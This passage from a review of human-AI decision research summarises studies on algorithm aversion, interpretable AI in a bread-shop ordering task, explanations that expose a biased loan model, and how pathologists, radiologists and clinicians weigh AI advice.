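The differences between rows could be due to chance. Learning the outcomes reduced errors further in the combined data, but the reduction was small compared with the rise in trust and wasn't significant in the second experiment alone. Ahn and colleagues found that people who learned the outcomes sometimes overshot the model's advice or went against it. For example, someone who first estimates 40 percent and then sees a prediction of 60 might change their estimate to 70 or to 30.

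Seeing the outcomes made participants follow the model more overall, which seems to contradict the finding that people abandon a model after seeing it err. The studies partly agree, because participants followed the model less right after a case in which following it had made them less accurate. They may differ because these participants could decide how much weight to give each prediction, whereas the business-school participants had to accept all of the model's predictions or none. Neither team tested this explanation.

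In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues studied a task in which a good decision often looks bad afterwards. In 2022, they had 609 people online play a bread shop manager who orders loaves each day before knowing the demand. An order of 600 loaves may be the best choice on average and still leave 400 unsold on a day when customers want only 200.

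In each of 30 rounds, participants decided on an order and could then replace it with an algorithm's, except in a control group that had no algorithm. The other groups each received different information about the algorithm. At the end, everyone rated their trust in AI from 1 to 7.

| Information about the algorithm | Rounds in which people followed it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| General description only | 45% | 4.1 |
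| Why it makes its recommendations | 47% | 4.2 |
| How it calculates them, step by step | 40% | 3.9 |
| Both why and how | 36% | 4.3 |
| Its running profit next to their own | 48% | 4.8 |

People who received both explanations followed the algorithm significantly less than those who received only a general description. The evidence that the step-by-step account alone had this effect is weaker. Following the algorithm less was a mistake here, because fewer than one participant in ten earned more than the algorithm did, and participants would have earned about 10 percent more on average by always following it.

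Altintas and colleagues attribute the drop to what they call computational overconfidence, meaning that once people can follow a calculation, they think they can do it better themselves. The researchers inferred this from participants' comments and did not test it. Interviews with employees suggested a similar reason for Tapestry's result.

Showing people the running profit seems to have raised their trust. But the researchers recruited this group four months after the others, so the groups may have differed in other ways. People in this group also did not follow the algorithm significantly more often than people given only a general description.

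Trust and use even moved in opposite directions. People followed the algorithm in 48 percent of rounds when demand was very unpredictable and 38 percent when demand was steady, but their average trust was one point lower when demand was unpredictable. Altintas and colleagues suggest that people who doubt the algorithm may still follow it because they have even less confidence in themselves. A company that relied on a staff survey could therefore misjudge how much its employees use a model.

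### When better understanding lowers trust

A drop in acceptance is welcome if the model is bad, though in the bread shop, people who lost interest in the algorithm lost money. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied a model that recommended loans to 24 percent of men and 1.4 percent of women. They showed its recommendations to people online, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, along with one of six explanatory displays, including versions of LIME and SHAP. Participants answered questions about what the model had recommended and which features had mattered, then rated its fairness and their trust in it.

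People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, though the correlation was modest (−0.28). A statistical analysis suggested that this was almost entirely because they were more likely to notice the model's bias.

The researchers then ran three experiments to test cause and effect. Their surveys had 818 participants in total. The changes in the table are measured in standard deviations.

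| Change | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stating each feature's contribution instead of leaving people to infer it | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a more complicated display for the same biased model | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first two experiments, trust fell when people got a clearer view of an unfair model and rose when the model became fairer, as it should. In the third, trust rose because the bias was harder to see, although the model was just as unfair. A software company that chose its displays by asking customers how much they trusted the model would probably pick the one that made the bias harder to see.

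The bias in this study was unusually easy to suspect because sex was one of only five features and most people know that lenders shouldn't use it. Some participants thought even the fairer model discriminated, simply because sex and age were listed as features. Their distrust was partly a reaction to those words, and they might not react the same way to an equally harmful feature with an innocent-sounding name, such as "history of asthma".

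Kaufman and colleagues also measured trust only by ratings, and no decision depended on participants' answers. Participants trusted the model more when they expected it to give them a loan. Lower trust protects people only if someone then rejects the bad output or repairs the model, but the nurses who trusted wrong recommendations less still accepted half of them.

### What professionals ask for

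Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists about a neural network for diagnosing prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for individual outputs, the pathologists wanted to know the model's general strengths and limitations and what its developers had designed it to do. Test results and documentation can provide much of this additional information even if the model is a black box.

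Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The AI tools there often disagreed with a radiologist's first judgement and gave no reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in two departments did not use the AI's results in their final judgements, while those in the third regularly did and routinely checked each result against their own knowledge.

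Being able to check the output may therefore matter more than having it explained, which would fit Fok and Weld's argument about verification. The comparison is only suggestive, because the three departments used different tools for different diagnoses, and some results may be easier to check than others.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman et al., 2023) gave 24 intensive-care clinicians AI treatment recommendations for sepsis. Explanations generally raised their confidence in the AI, but the clinicians still often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another. For example, a clinician might give the recommended fluid but wait an hour before starting a drug to raise blood pressure. Partial acceptance may be sensible when a clinician can't fully reconcile the advice with her own view.

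Other professionals were quicker to dismiss such advice. The caseworkers in Douglas County looked for faults in the tool, and the endoscopists often said only that the advice felt wrong. If people can give reasons like these without seeing how a model works, an explanation might just give them better reasons to dismiss its advice.

### Control, a track record and a part in development

Control over the output has the best experimental support of these ways to raise acceptance. But it could also make a bad model more attractive, because people like being able to adjust a prediction even when the adjustment is too small to correct much. These experiments also do not show that control would have the same effect on professionals, whom Dietvorst and colleagues name as an especially useful group to study next.

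Users can also help build the model. Tapestry's employees accepted advice more often from the model they knew respected colleagues had helped develop, although the two models also differed in other ways. Involving users can improve the model as well as its reputation. On the pneumonia project, for example, the doctors could explain the asthma rule. But a colleague's involvement is a good reason to trust a model only if the colleague could find its faults and have them corrected.

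A model's track record is more closely tied to whether it deserves acceptance, but a short record can easily mislead. In the first business-school study, 90 people compared their own predictions with the model's for 15 students. The model was better on average, but 29 of the 90 did not see it do better than they did. A doctor who judges a model by her last 15 patients could be misled in the same way, so a hospital would do better to pool results from all its staff. Courts and child-protection agencies would find this harder, because they often never learn what would have happened if they had decided differently.

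Even a long record can hide a dangerous rule, as the accurate neural networks in the pneumonia project probably did with asthma.
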